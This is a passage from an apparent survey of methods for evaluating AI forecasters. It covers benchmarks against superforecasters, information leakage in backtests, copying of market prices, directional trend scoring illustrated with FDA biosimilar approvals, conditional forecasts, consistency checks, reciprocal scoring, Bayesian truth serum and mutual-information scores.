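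OpenForesight's questions are also less open than "open-ended" suggests. Language models wrote 744,963 of them. Chandak and colleagues filtered out invalid questions, kept the best one from each article and dealt with those that gave away the answer, which left 150,500. A filter on answer type cut these to 62,279, and a date limit cut them to 52,183. Each remaining question has a single, non-numeric answer, usually one to three words long. About 65% of the answers are names of people or places.

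"Open-ended" here means that the model gets no list of options, but each question still has one correct answer that a matcher can recognize. A question about how many biosimilars the FDA will approve next year would not qualify because its answer is a number, and one about how new approval rules will change the drug industry would not qualify because it has no short answer. The format adds to yes-or-no forecasting because a model asked which company the US government will buy a stake in has to produce the company's name. Chandak and colleagues left out longer forecasts because "it is unclear how to grade these".

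### How models compare with people

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events. It compares models' forecasts with those of superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record. Half of the questions are dataset questions, which a program generates from data series such as stock prices. The other half are market questions, which come from forecasting platforms, including prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of such a contract can serve as a probability.

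In early 2026, superforecasters led the best models by 0.017 Brier points, according to Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*. They extrapolated that models would match superforecasters in November. By July, several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The leading system, from Cassi AI, had a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if it and the superforecasters were equally good, there would be a 41% chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16.

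A high p-value means the test found no clear difference, which is weaker than showing there is none. The comparison with people is also indirect. The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, and Bastani and colleagues noted that the superforecasters and the latest models had answered none of the same questions. The institute therefore adjusts the scores for question difficulty, and says this extrapolation becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new round of human forecasts for fall 2026.

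Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* criticizes the comparison more strongly. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' forecasts, so it has a commercial interest in their staying ahead of models. The paper objects that the people in the 2024 sample worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their estimates. This is a fair objection to the claim that models match superforecasters at their best, but it does not affect the narrower claim that models match the individuals in the sample.

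FutureEval, a series of tournaments on the forecasting site Metaculus, has more recent human forecasts. It compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems, or bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026) reports that the professionals were ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). The points are on a head-to-head scale rather than Brier scores, and zero means that the teams did equally well.

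| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead was statistically significant in three of the four seasons up to mid-2025, but in neither season of 2026. The best individual professionals may still have an advantage, since four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. The result also applies only to the best bots, as a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

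Other recent accounts agree that the gap has become small. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) reported that AI systems held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus competition in August, while it was still under way. He works with an AI forecasting company, and had argued a year earlier that models could not compete with the best people. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) wrote in November that AI forecasters equal or beat top humans on traditional questions. He was referring mostly to specialized systems, and estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind.

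### Information from after the forecast date

ForecastBench and FutureEval collect forecasts before anyone knows the answers. This is the safest design, but researchers must wait weeks or months for the scores. Many therefore use backtests, which ask about past events and try to limit the model to information from before a chosen date. If later information reaches the model, the test partly measures how well the model looks things up.

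*Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) shows how much a forecasting system's score can depend on the information it can access. Murphy's system had a Brier Index of 77.1 on market questions from ForecastBench, and 84.2 when it was also given the market price. Removing the date limit on its searches as well raised the index to about 91. Replacing the system's language model with a weaker one lowered the index by only 3.8 points.

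Leaks can be hard to notice. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A model that knows the test takes place in 2025 can work out that the answer is "no", because she would have turned 100 in 2026 and nobody could have confirmed a "yes" yet. A model could infer answers in a similar way for at least 3.8% of the questions in one existing benchmark and at least 10% in another.

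Date limits on search engines also fail. Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020. One result had the wrong date and contained later information. Another was an article about the Electoral College, a topic that became an obvious match for that date only after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. An article published before the cutoff can therefore still leak later information through its place in the search results.

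A model may also have learned the outcome in training. GPT-4o behaved as if it knew nothing after October 2023, its official cutoff, but when told that its cutoff was November 2023, it correctly dated a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to November 15. Paleka and colleagues caution that it may have guessed, because newspapers had discussed the meeting in October. They suggest using only events from after a model's release, or at least a few months after its stated cutoff.

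Wang, Wang and Deng tried to prevent all these leaks in FABench, a backtest with 287 questions. They set the forecast date at July 1, 2026, after the training cutoffs of the models they tested. The models could search the live web and an archive of pages saved before that date. Before they saw a new web page, a separate language model checked it for later information, without seeing the question or its answer. It withheld 16% of about 303,000 pages. A more careful check of 3,087 pages found later information in only 14 that had passed. Without searching, the best model had a Brier Index of 55.0, only five points above the score for always answering 50%, so the models had probably not learned the outcomes in training.

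A question's wording can also leak the answer. Over 40% of the questions that Chandak and colleagues selected for OpenForesight contained the answer, although their instructions forbade this. A model trained on such questions became worse at forecasting, perhaps because it learned to look for the answer in the question.

### The choice of questions

A fair score on one set of questions may be a poor guide to performance on another. Paleka and colleagues found that 3,220 of 6,402 questions in an earlier version of ForecastBench came from a database of armed conflicts and followed a few fixed templates. Questions on prediction markets are also skewed toward certain topics, such as sports and cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket. Good Judgment objects that even some market questions, such as whether July 2026 will be the warmest July on record, can be answered from a data series and are not the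 questions decision-makers bring to it.

Questions written from news articles have a different bias, because newspapers mostly report things that happened. If a company closes early in 2025, few later articles will mention it, so a program that generates questions from those articles is unlikely to include one about the company's third-quarter revenue. A forecaster in 2024 could reasonably have faced that question, and the correct answer would have been zero.

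The mix of questions can reverse a ranking. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark with 50 questions about events that have a 50% chance and 50 about events that have a 5% chance. A forecaster who always states these chances has an average Brier score of 0.25 on the 50% questions and 0.0475 on the 5% questions. One who predicts every rare event perfectly but still scores 0.25 on the 50% questions averages 0.125 overall. Another who still scores 0.0475 on the rare events but improves to 0.15 on the 50% questions averages about 0.10, and so ranks higher. Which forecaster is more useful depends on the purpose, and anyone worried about rare events such as earthquakes would prefer the one who predicts them perfectly, despite the lower rank.

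Brier scores from different sets of questions are not directly comparable. Murphy found that differences in difficulty between questions accounted for 62% of the variation in scores, and therefore compared systems on the same questions. ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty, but the adjustment has side effects. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) reports that the superforecasters' published index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months, although their forecasts and their results relative to the market had not changed. The scale had moved because the questions in the whole pool had become harder.

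Scores can also mislead when many questions depend on the same event. Suppose one election, which either party is equally likely to win, decides the answers to twenty questions. An honest forecaster says 50% each time and is certain to score 0.25. A gambler picks one party and gives each outcome 90% if it follows from that party winning and 10% if it doesn't. The gambler scores 0.01 if that party wins and 0.81 if it loses. The gambler's expected score of 0.41 is much worse, but the gambler still has an even chance of beating the honest forecaster. A proper scoring rule gives honest forecasters the best expected score, but not necessarily the best chance of ranking first. Paleka and colleagues warn that the top model among many may rank first because of overconfidence and luck. They recommend testing forecasters over several separate periods, so that one election cannot decide every result.

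### Repeating the market price

A model can also get a good Brier score by doing little more than copying market prices, because those prices are often good forecasts. On ForecastBench's market questions, the models on the main leaderboard are allowed to use the market price, which the superforecasters also saw. Good Judgment points out that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown.

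Dominus calculated that a forecaster who submitted the market price shown would have had a Brier Index of 70.93 in August 2026. The superforecasters scored 4.67 points higher, and Cassi's system 5.67 points higher. ForecastBench's own models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Most of their advantage over always saying 50% therefore came from the market price, and they would have scored higher by copying it exactly.

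Dominus tested 527 forecasters against the market price, and 442 did significantly worse. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests, which is needed because a few of so many forecasters would beat the market by luck. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. Both did significantly better without the correction, and Dominus considers it fair to omit it for them because other people had singled them out before the analysis. Murphy had obtained a similar result in a smaller backtest in April. His own system beat the market price, but the four leading systems he compared it with were statistically indistinguishable from it.

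Dominus acknowledges that a forecast close to the market price does not prove that the model copied it. Two well-informed forecasters will often agree, especially on questions that are nearly settled, and half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Paleka and colleagues propose giving every model the market price and scoring only its improvement over that price, so that a model would get no credit for copying.

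Another option is to hide the price. Wang, Wang and Deng blocked the known prediction-market sites in FABench, and the best three of their eight models still scored slightly better than Polymarket's prices on the 54 questions that allowed a comparison. This is better evidence of independent forecasting than a high score from a model that saw the price, although 54 questions are too few to show that the models forecast better than the market. But on about a quarter of all 287 questions, the same models did worse on average than a forecaster who always says 50%.

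## Trend judgement: scoring only the direction of a prediction

A forecaster may not know how many biosimilars the FDA will approve next year, but may still have good reason to expect more than this year. Trend judgement scores only whether the predicted direction is correct. In *PIKE-RAG*, Wang and colleagues suggest it for predictive questions of this kind.

The evaluator compares the later value, y, with a starting value, b. A threshold, t, separates real changes from those too small to count:

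- up, if y − b is greater than t
- down, if y − b is less than −t
- unchanged, in all other cases

If t is 0, only an exact tie counts as unchanged. A numerical prediction is labelled the same way and is correct if its label matches the outcome's.

The evaluator should fix the quantity, the period, the starting value and the threshold before the outcome is known. Wang, Nan and Li (2026), in *Aligned, Conflicting, or Unspecified?*, do this for series such as hourly temperatures. They compare the average of the next 12 values with the average of the last 12 and label the change upward, downward or stable. They use different thresholds for weather, financial prices and visits to Wikipedia pages.

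Other kinds of forecast contain more information than a direction. A point forecast is a single number, such as 20 approvals. An interval forecast is a range with a stated chance of containing the outcome, such as an 80% chance of 15 to 22 approvals. A full probability distribution gives a probability for every possible total. An evaluator can derive a direction from a point forecast, or the probability of a rise from a distribution, but cannot recover a number from "up".

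### Biosimilar approvals

The FDA's drug center approved 18 biosimilars in 2025, bringing the total since 2015 to 81, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation*. It had also approved 18 in 2024, then a record, as Serebrov (2025) reported in *2024 a banner year for US biosimilar approvals*. In 2023 it approved only five, according to ChemDiv's *FDA biosimilar approvals set for record-breaking year amid US pricing reforms* (2025).

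Suppose that three people made forecasts for 2025 at the start of that year:

| Forecast | Result, with 18 approvals |
|---|---|
| More than in 2024 | Wrong, because the total was the same |
| 20 | Too high by 2 |
| 15 to 22, with 80% confidence | The range contains the total |

Checking only whether a range contains the total would favor very wide ranges, such as 0 to 100. The interval score prevents this by adding the width of the range to a penalty for missing the total, so lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance between the total and the nearest end of the range. If the total is 18, the range from 15 to 22 scores 7, and the range from 0 to 100 scores 100. The range from 19 to 22 scores 13, with 3 for its width and 10 for missing by one.

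The first forecast in the table resembles a real one. GlobalData, a data company cited by ChemDiv, expected 2025 to break the 2024 record for approvals, partly because 18 biologics would lose patent protection that year, up from 14 in 2024. By the FDA's count, 2025 fell one approval short of a new record, so trend judgement gives the forecast no credit.

The same prediction of a rise would have been right with a different starting value:

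| Starting value | Verdict on "up" for 2025 |
|---|---|
| Total for 2024: 18 | Wrong |
| Total for 2023: 5 | Right |
| Yearly average for 2015–2024: 6.3 | Right |

The score also depends on the threshold. The point forecast of 20 has the right direction if changes of up to two approvals count as "unchanged", but the wrong direction if the threshold is zero.

The date of a count also affects which direction is recorded. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) counted 16 approvals by early December. Anyone who compared that number with the full-year total for 2024 would have recorded a fall.

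The two totals must also follow the same counting rule. ChemDiv's article gives 19 approvals for 2024, and comparing that with the FDA's 18 for 2025 would again suggest a fall. The drug maker Samsung Bioepis counted 92 approved biosimilars by March 2026, according to Indian Pharma Post's *Biosimilars gain momentum as US market sees 92 approvals* (2026). That is 11 more than the FDA's total at the end of 2025, and a different rule probably explains part of the gap. Even the FDA uses more than one rule, since its *CDER Billable Biosimilar Product List* (2025) treats each strength of a drug as a separate product.

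### Base rates and skill

If most series rise, a forecaster can be right most of the time by always saying "up". Suppose that 80 of 100 series rise and 20 fall. One forecaster says "up" every time, and a model tries to tell the series apart:

| Forecaster | Rises caught | Falls caught | Right in total | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "up" | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80 | 0 |
| Model | 64 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 78 | 0.5 |

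The model is right less often, but it catches 80% of the rises and 70% of the falls. The skill score captures this difference:

Skill = share of rises caught + share of falls caught − 1

The model scores 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5, and the forecaster who always says "up" scores 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. A perfect forecaster scores 1. Someone who says "up" at random 60% of the time would correctly predict about 60% of the rises and 40% of the falls, which also gives a score of 0.

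The skill score gives the 20 falls as much total weight as the 80 rises, which may not suit the user. The model misses 16 rises and 6 falls, while "always up" misses all 20 falls. If all mistakes are equally bad, "always up" is slightly better. The model is better once missing a fall is about 1.15 times as bad as missing a rise.

*When Directional Accuracy Lies* (Cheung, 2026) describes a stock-forecasting project in which the effect of a rising market was nearly mistaken for forecasting skill. An early version of the system, built on a model trained on time series rather than text, seemed to predict the direction of prices over about six months with almost 80% accuracy, but this figure came from only about 45 forecasts. When Cheung recreated the conditions with many more stocks, the system was right 62.6% of the time, less often than always predicting a rise, which was right 70.4% of the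 time. Cheung used the companies currently in the stock indexes, which leaves out those that had dropped out and so makes rises look more common than they were.

Cheung's main measure is excess accuracy, the model's accuracy minus that of "always up". In a fuller test over several periods, excess accuracy was close to zero for most forecast lengths. A model can have skill without beating "always up". For example, the model in the table above has an excess accuracy of −2 percentage points and a skill score of 0.5.

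### The Pesaran-Timmermann test

A skill score above zero may be due to luck. *A Simple Nonparametric Test of Predictive Performance* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 1992) provides a test for predictions of direction that compares the number of correct predictions with the number expected if the predictions were unrelated to the outcomes.

In the example, the model predicts "up" 70 times, 64 of them correctly, and "down" 30 times. If these predictions were assigned to the series at random, about 56 of the 70 "up" predictions would be right, because 80% of the series rise, and about 6 of the 30 "down" predictions would be right. Chance would therefore give about 62 correct predictions, while the model made 78. The gap of 16 is about 4.4 times its standard error, which is the typical size of such gaps when they are due to chance. The probability of getting a gap this large by chance is far below one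 in a thousand.

Shuffling has no effect on "always up", so the expected and actual numbers are both 80, and the test's formula divides zero by zero. Real Statistics' *Pesaran-Timmermann Test* notes that the result is undefined if all the predictions, or all the outcomes, have the same sign.

A significant result shows that the predictions are related to the outcomes, but the model may still be right no more often than "always up", as in this example. The calculation above also treats the 100 series as independent. If they are share prices that all fell in the same crash, they provide much less evidence than 100 separate events.

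### Language models and stock prices

In *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 396 forecasts for companies in the S&P 500, a US stock index. Each model could look up prices and news from before a given date, then had to predict the stock's return over one to 126 trading days. The dates ran from May 2025 to June 2026. Guo and colleagues compared the models with a momentum rule, which assumes that recent price movements will continue.

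| Forecaster | Right direction (%) | Size agreement (0–100) | Combined score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 81.6 | 64.2 | 52.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.4 | 60.4 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5.6 | 78.2 | 58.2 | 45.5 |
| Momentum rule | 60.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |

The combined score is zero if the direction is wrong, and otherwise rises as the predicted size gets closer to the real one. If a stock gains 5%, a forecast of 3% scores about 75, and a forecast of 0.5% scores about 18. GPT-5.6 beat the momentum rule by 18 percentage points on direction, but by only 3.5 points on the combined score. Its predicted movements were typically about 39% as large as the real ones.

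Only 51% of the stocks rose, so base rates do not explain the models' accuracy. But the models leaned toward predicting "up". GPT-5.6 predicted a rise in 69% of cases. Given its accuracy, this implies that it correctly predicted about 96% of the rises and 59% of the falls, for a skill score of about 0.55.

The choice of forecasts made these results look better than they would be in practice. Guo and colleagues kept a case only if the evidence available at the time supported what the stock later did. If a company had excellent news and its price then fell, the case would probably not qualify. In the last test period, 130 of 412 candidates passed. When Guo and colleagues used all 412, all three models' combined scores fell by about a third. All three models scored below the momentum rule on both sets.

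Some of the outcomes may also have been in the models' training data. The models came out between June and August 2026, and their combined scores fell by roughly 15 to 45 points from the first test period to the last, while the momentum rule's score hardly changed. Two models that Guo and colleagues trained on stock data ending in 2023 lost only 2 or 3 points. This pattern is consistent with a leak (see "Scoring forecasts against what happened") but does not prove one.

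### Economic data and other series

A live test avoids that problem. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models with web search estimate 16 US economic indicators, such as inflation and employment, before the official releases. They measured direction from the consensus forecast of professional economists rather than from the previous month's figure, so "up" meant higher than economists expected. This is harder to predict because the consensus already reflects well-known trends.

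In July and August 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5 working alone got this direction right for 38% of releases. A team of agents using the same model, including one that checked the estimates independently, got 54% right. Two months of 16 mostly monthly indicators provide only about 30 releases, so 54% is not clearly better than chance. The team also departed less from the consensus, with predicted surprises that averaged 0.26 on a standardized scale, compared with 0.97 for the single model and 0.62 for the real surprises. Zhao and colleagues point out that large departures help only if the direction is right often enough.

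A model's accuracy on direction can improve while its numerical error gets worse, or the reverse. Wang, Nan and Li gave models a series of past values, with or without a related text such as a weather report. In one case, temperatures in Paducah had been rising when a report predicted arctic air. A model could correctly predict cooling and still greatly overestimate the drop. When the text contradicted the recent trend, adding it raised the small model Qwen3-8B's accuracy on direction from 46% to 54% but increased its numerical error by 26%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on both, while GPT-6.1 Sol's numerical error fell slightly but its accuracy on direction got worse.

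Forecasting models designed to keep numerical errors small may have no skill at predicting direction. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) reports that models trained to minimize squared error predicted direction with an average accuracy of 50.08%.

Measured accuracy also depends on how the evaluator obtains the direction. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compares two ways to determine whether new information moves a model's forecast up, down or not at all: asking the model directly, and subtracting its earlier stated probability from its later one. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 reached an accuracy of nearly 0.49 with the direct question and 0.34 with subtraction, which is about what random guessing among three labels would give. Small errors in the two probabilities can hide or reverse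 a small difference between them.

### Uses and limits

Trend judgement is useful when an answer is too vague for other scores. "Approvals should rise next year as more patents expire" contains no number or probability, but an evaluator can still check its direction against the FDA's list. The outcome becomes a one-word reference answer, and the evaluator needs no expert or LLM judge to compare the prediction with it.

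Trend judgement ignores the size of a change. FDA biosimilar approvals rose from five to 18 in 2024, so forecasts of 6 and 60 for that year would both have been right. The smaller rise from one approval in 2015 to three in 2016, listed in Big Molecule Watch's *Biosimilar FDA Approvals Tracker* (2026), would count just as much. Trend judgement also ignores timing within the period, so a forecast that a share price will be higher in six months is right even if the price first falls by half. Unlike the Brier score, it doesn't consider how confident the forecaster was.

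A forecaster can predict the correct direction without understanding the cause. In June 2024, the FDA proposed to stop requiring certain studies for interchangeable biosimilars, a change that Managed Healthcare Executive credits with cutting manufacturers' costs and development times. A model might have correctly predicted the 2024 rise in biosimilar approvals for this reason. But the FDA approved Hercessi, one of that year's biosimilars, on April 25, before it published the proposal. Finding such a mistake requires reading the model's explanation (see "Qualitative analysis of a forecast's reasoning").

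## Forecasts that no outcome will settle

Brier scores and trend judgement both need an outcome to compare with the forecast. For three kinds of forecast, that outcome may never exist or may come too late to be useful:

- A conditional forecast says what will happen if something else happens first. Suppose a model predicts that the FDA will approve at least 25 biosimilars in the year after Congress doubles its budget. If Congress leaves the budget alone, nobody can score the forecast.
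- A causal forecast says what difference a choice would make, such as how many more biosimilars the FDA would approve with the doubled budget than without it. Congress can set only one budget for the year, so nobody can observe both numbers.
- A distant forecast is about something too far off to wait for. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century.

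### Conditional forecasts and causes

A conditional forecast doesn't show whether the condition would cause the outcome, even if the condition comes true. Alexander imagines someone in 2025 who wants to know whether a Democratic victory in 2026 would harm the economy, and so asks how likely a bad economy is in 2027 if the Democrats win. But a bad economy in 2026 could make the Republican president unpopular, help the Democrats win, and then continue into 2027.

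Suppose that the economy is equally likely to be good or bad in 2026, and that the election result has no effect on it:

| Economy in 2026 | Chance that the Democrats win | Chance of a bad economy in 2027, whoever wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 80% | 70% |
| Good | 30% | 20% |

The correct conditional forecast is a 56% chance of a bad economy in 2027 if the Democrats win and 31% if they lose, although the election result has no effect on the economy. Researchers write P(Y | X) for the chance of Y in the cases where X happens, and P(Y | do(X)) for the chance of Y if someone makes X happen. Here P(bad economy | Democrats win) is 56%, but P(bad economy | do(Democrats win)) is 45%, the same as P(bad economy | do(Republicans win)). A proper scoring rule applied to the conditional question rewards a forecast of 56%, but that forecast would mislead a voter who took it to show the effect of electing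 the Democrats.

Karger and colleagues use mask mandates to illustrate the same problem. A forecaster who believes that mandates save lives may still predict more COVID-19 deaths if there is a mandate, because governments are most likely to impose one when many people are dying.

Language models make such forecasts too. In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, Claude Opus 5 put the chance of an AI disaster costing over $1 billion at 62% if a US law paused the training of the most advanced AI systems, and at 8% if not. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing. It reasoned that such a sudden change of policy would probably follow a major shock, and that this shock, rather than the law, could cause the damage.

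One remedy is to make separate forecasts for each state of the common cause. In the table above, for any given state of the 2026 economy, the chance of a bad economy in 2027 is the same whoever wins, which correctly shows that the election has no effect. Alexander notes that ten yes-or-no causes would require forecasts for 1,024 combinations, too many for a person but feasible for a model. The method fails if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause, and no outcome will reveal the omission.

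FutureSearch, a forecasting company, instead tells its model to imagine advising someone who is about to make a decision. It considers the resulting forecasts causal if a single person supplies the context, will soon make the decision and cannot easily reverse it, as when a grantmaker chooses whether to fund an application. As evidence, the company offers its impression of the model's reasoning and the model's record on ordinary questions, but neither shows that the model's causal forecasts are accurate. Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions.

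### Consistency checks

Without an outcome, an evaluator can still check a model's forecasts against one another. If a model gives an event a 60% chance of happening and a 50% chance of not happening, at least one of these numbers is wrong, because they should add up to 100%. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested models with ten such rules, including these three:

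| Check | Rule | Always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | Passes |
| Consequence, if A implies B | P(A) ≤ P(B) | Passes |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | Fails, because 0.5 × 0.5 is not 0.5 |

They measured how serious an inconsistency is by the profit that a bettor could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. Suppose the model in the example would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens, and 50 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. A bettor who sells it both tickets collects $1.10 and pays out exactly $1. Paleka and colleagues used a logarithmic version of this bet, in which the guaranteed profit for the negation check is

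−2 log[√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)]

Here p is the stated chance that the event happens and q the stated chance that it doesn't. The profit is zero when p + q = 1. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give a profit of about 0.01, which Paleka and colleagues chose as the threshold for failing a check. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give a profit of about 0.057 because the formula is more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%.

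By this standard, OpenAI's o1-mini failed the negation check more than half the time. To test whether more consistent models are also more accurate, Paleka and colleagues compared several models' inconsistency with their Brier scores on questions that had already resolved. On questions from forecasting platforms, the correlation was 0.92 for the conditional check and 0.60 for negation. On questions written from news articles, it was 0.71 for the conditional check but −0.36 for negation, so models that were more consistent on negation tended to be less accurate.

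Part of the positive correlation arises because better models are both more consistent and more accurate. The combined result of all ten checks correlated with Brier scores at 0.62 and 0.49 on the two sets of questions. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge test unrelated to forecasting, correlated with the same Brier scores at 0.55 and 0.38. A second measure of inconsistency correlated more strongly, at 0.85 and 0.66, but the study included few models.

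Consistency is also a poor target. Paleka and colleagues built a system that adjusted a model's forecasts to remove inconsistencies. The adjusted forecasts were more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they were not reliably more consistent on other checks or more accurate.

All these checks assume that correct probabilities obey the rules of probability, so a clear violation proves an error. Passing the checks is much weaker evidence that the forecasts are accurate. A model that assigns 50% to everything passes several checks, and one that relies on a detailed but false account of the world could pass them all. For example, a model that wrongly predicts the FDA will close in 2030 could give consistent forecasts for every later year. The checks are therefore most useful for finding bad distant forecasts early. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that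 will resolve by 2028.

### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring for questions that cannot be resolved. They divide skilled forecasters into two groups and score each person by how close their forecast is to the other group's median. A forecaster who expects the other group to be careful and honest should do best by working out the most accurate answer, since the other group's median is likely to be close to it.

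Other strategies can win too. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must predict deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they all give the same number. They could answer 0 without any effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. If all three answer 0, they win, and none of them gains by changing their answer. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always works carefully, and expect careful work to lead everyone to the same number, their best choice is to work carefully too.

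The method fails if forecasters expect the others to share a bias, because they score better by copying the bias than by correcting it. It can also discourage them from using information that only they have. To counter this, Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Friends on opposite teams could also agree on their answers in advance.

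Karger and colleagues ran a randomized experiment in which 1,284 people recruited online forecast ten short-term quantities, such as oil prices and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for being closest to the outcomes, and another group prizes for being closest to a panel of superforecasters. The two groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both were more accurate than a third group whose prizes were awarded by lottery. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the group scored against the panel did slightly worse than the group scored against outcomes (p = 0.03). The result suggests that people try nearly as hard to match experts as to match outcomes, at least when they can expect the experts to be roughly right. That expectation is harder to justify for a forecast about the next century.

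In August 2020, Karger and colleagues used the method for causal questions. Two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 under current policies and under each of 13 alternatives. The teams did not communicate, but they ranked the policies in much the same order by lives saved in 2020 (a correlation of 0.83). They estimated that a combination of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives, over 40,000.

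The teams were much less accurate about the number that could be checked. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 under current policies was 280,000, and the reported total was almost 379,000. Their ranking of policies could still be right, because someone can underestimate an epidemic and still know which measures work best. Later research supported parts of the ranking, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But several studies found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters considered the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues note that the stay-at-home order in their study was stricter than many that governments imposed.

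The agreement between the teams is weak evidence of accuracy, because they could draw on the same published models and news and so make the same mistakes. The problem would be worse with two copies of one language model, which could predict each other very well even if their forecasts were useless. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock) nevertheless proposes reciprocal scoring for long-range forecasts of threats to humanity, to supplement scoring against outcomes.

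### Bayesian truth serum

Reciprocal scoring rewards agreement, so it disadvantages someone with a correct but unusual opinion. Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, can reward a minority opinion. Each person gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. An answer earns a high score if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more people give it than the group predicted.

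Suppose 100 people say whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. (It is Canberra.)

| Answer | Actual share | Average predicted share | Actual ÷ predicted | Score (logarithm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 60% | 75% | 0.8 | −0.22 |
| Canberra | 40% | 25% | 1.6 | 0.47 |

Most people choose Sydney, but Canberra is surprisingly common. Those who know that the capital is Canberra also know that many people get it wrong, so they predict many votes for Sydney. Those who choose Sydney expect almost everyone to agree with them. (The full method uses a geometric average of the predictions, and adds a second score for predicting the shares accurately.)

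Honest answers have an advantage because people usually treat their own opinion as a sign of what others think. People who like a film expect it to be more popular than people who dislike it do. Those who like it should therefore expect "like" to be more common than the group as a whole predicts, and so to earn the higher score. This reasoning assumes that there are many respondents, that the others answer honestly, and that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and differs only in their own experience.

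*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* describes tests in which people said which brand names and scientific terms they recognized. A third of the items were made up. The scores heavily penalized people who claimed to recognize these, and paying people according to their scores made them more truthful. This is good evidence that the method can reward honesty about what people know, but honest people can still be wrong about the future.

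The same rule can be used to choose an answer. Overcoming Bias' *Surprising Popularity* describes a study in Nature that treated surprisingly common answers as more likely to be true, and notes that the method works without anyone learning the truth later. But a false answer can also be surprisingly common, and the rule would then favor it. This could happen if 40% of a group had read the same false report that a drug law will pass, while the others didn't know about the report and expected almost nobody to predict that the law would pass.

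### Mutual information

Mutual-information scores use a similar idea for free text. If two people have understood the same research paper, reading one person's review should make the other's easier to predict. Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*, turned this into a score called GEM (Generative Estimator for Mutual Information). The score for a review x, compared with another person's review y, is

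log P(y given x) − log P(y)

A language model estimates the probability of review y with and without having read review x. If reading x makes y ten times as probable, the score is log 10, or about 2.3. If x doesn't change y's probability, the score is 0. Before the comparison, GPT-4o rewrites both reviews in a standard style so that similar phrasing doesn't count as shared information. A variant called GEM-S also shows the language model the paper's abstract before it makes either prediction, so a review gets no credit for repeating the abstract.

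The other review can be imperfect, but it must contain real information about the paper, and the two reviewers must have worked independently. Xu and colleagues prove that under these conditions a review scores higher on average than a degraded version of itself, provided the language model's probabilities are accurate enough. The proof doesn't cover two reviews that each contain something the other lacks.

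Xu and colleagues compared GEM and GEM-S scores with an instructor's grades for about 180 student reviews of project proposals. The correlation with the grades was 0.43 for GEM, 0.48 for GEM-S and 0.54 for GPT-4o acting as an LLM judge. But on conference reviews, the judge's scores rose when they added meaningless sentences to a review, and rose much more when they replaced the review with one written from the abstract alone. GEM and GEM-S scores did not rise significantly with the added sentences, and fell for the reviews based only on abstracts.

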